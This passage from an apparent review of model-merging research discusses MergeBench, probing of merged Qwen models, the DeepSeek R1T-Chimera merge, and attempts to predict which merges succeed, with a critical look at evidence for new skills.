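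MergeBench contains the kind of parents the first view relies on, including a mathematics specialist and a multilingual specialist for every base model. But its mathematics problems are in English, and its tests in other languages cover general knowledge and common sense. MergeBench released all 40 specialists, so someone could merge those two for each base model and test the merged models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Swahili or Thai. This would be a fair test of a combined skill across eight base models.

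### Information that the scores don't show

A merge might also gain something that ordinary tests don't measure. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* looks for such gains inside the model. The researchers merged the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B separately with its mathematics and coding versions, using five methods for each pair. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the signals in each model's last layer. If a probe can predict a word's grammatical properties from those signals, the signals must contain that information. The probes cover more than 160 tasks on word structure, sentence structure, meaning, reasoning and text coherence.

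The merges mostly scored between their parents on ordinary tests, or below both on hard competition mathematics. But probes detected more information about word and sentence structure in nearly all the merges with the mathematics model than in either parent. The effect was smaller for merges with the coding model. The methods ranked similarly on the ordinary tests and the probes, with SLERP and plain averaging ahead of TIES and of DARE combined with TIES.

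The probe results show that a merge can exceed both parents in one respect while its test scores stay between theirs, but they are weak evidence of a new skill. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the models' probe results correlated only weakly with their test scores. All of these models also already handle word and sentence structure well. The evidence would be stronger if a probe found, in the merge, the answers to problems both parents fail, and a little training then got the merge, but not the parents, to give those answers.

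### A merge with 671 billion weights

Nearly all of these models are small by current standards. But in *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each, V3-0324, which answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length first. They tried many proportions of the two parents, and none of the merges was broken. This fits He and colleagues' finding that stronger models merge more easily.

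Klagges and colleagues measured general ability by averaging the scores on a 30-problem mathematics competition and a test of conversation. Ability rose fairly smoothly as they increased R1's share, so most merges scored between their parents. The researchers say that some merges "approach or exceed" the stronger parent, but with only 30 mathematics problems, a narrow lead over R1 would be weak evidence that a merge was better.

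One behaviour changed abruptly as R1's share of the merge grew. R1 writes a marker when it finishes reasoning and begins its answer, and V3-0324 does not. Merges with an R1 share of 50.4% or more usually wrote the marker, while those with a smaller share generally didn't. Because a parent may already have the behaviour, as R1 did here, a sudden change as the mix shifts gradually from one parent to the other is not evidence that merging has created a new ability, though it could look that way to someone who saw only the merges on either side of the change.

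The merge that the company released, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes all its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Routed experts are small sub-networks. Most layers in these models contain 256 of them, and each token passes through only eight. Chimera performs at about R1's level but writes about 40% fewer tokens, so it costs much less to run. Like the layer-swapping merges, it combines one parent's reasoning with another's way of answering. For many purposes it is a better product than either parent, but on test scores alone it roughly ties with R1.

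### Predicting which merges will succeed

It would help to know in advance which merges will beat their parents. Researchers have begun to predict how well merges will turn out, but they have mostly predicted how much of the parents' ability survives.

*Will it Merge?* (2026) defines a fine-tuned model's mergeability as how well the knowledge it gained in fine-tuning survives merging with other models. The paper measures this by merging each model repeatedly with different partners and counting how often the knowledge remains. Some models' knowledge survives most merges, while others' tends to disappear.

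Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that a merge's success also depends on the partner and the method. They fine-tuned image classifiers on 20 tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs with each of five methods. Before each merge, they took 28 measurements of the two parents, such as the angle between their task vectors. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to predict the outcome and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

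The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from about 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the classifier, so the predictions account for about a fifth to a half of the variation. The most useful measurements compared the parents' gradients, which describe how further training would change each model. When Zhou and colleagues left those out, the average correlation fell by 0.13 to 0.15. The five most important measurements overlapped by an average of 64% between methods, so a pair that merges well with one method may not do so with another.

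These predictions, like Lee and colleagues' method for predicting collapse, help more with avoiding bad merges than with finding merges that exceed their parents. Zhou and colleagues predict the merge's accuracy on each task relative to the specialist for that task, averaged over the two tasks, and they did not choose their images to require both skills at once. It is also unclear whether the same measurements would work for language models.

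Choosing merges by how well they preserve their parents' abilities may lead people away from the most interesting ones. Zhou and colleagues found that parents merge best when their gradients and task vectors are similar. But merging two identical parents would preserve all their abilities and add none. A tool that favoured similar parents might well have ranked the parents of the Japanese mathematics model low. To find merges like that one, researchers would need to predict how far a merge will outscore its best parent or, better, its new-solve rate. This would require a large set of merges with a record of every model's answer to every question.
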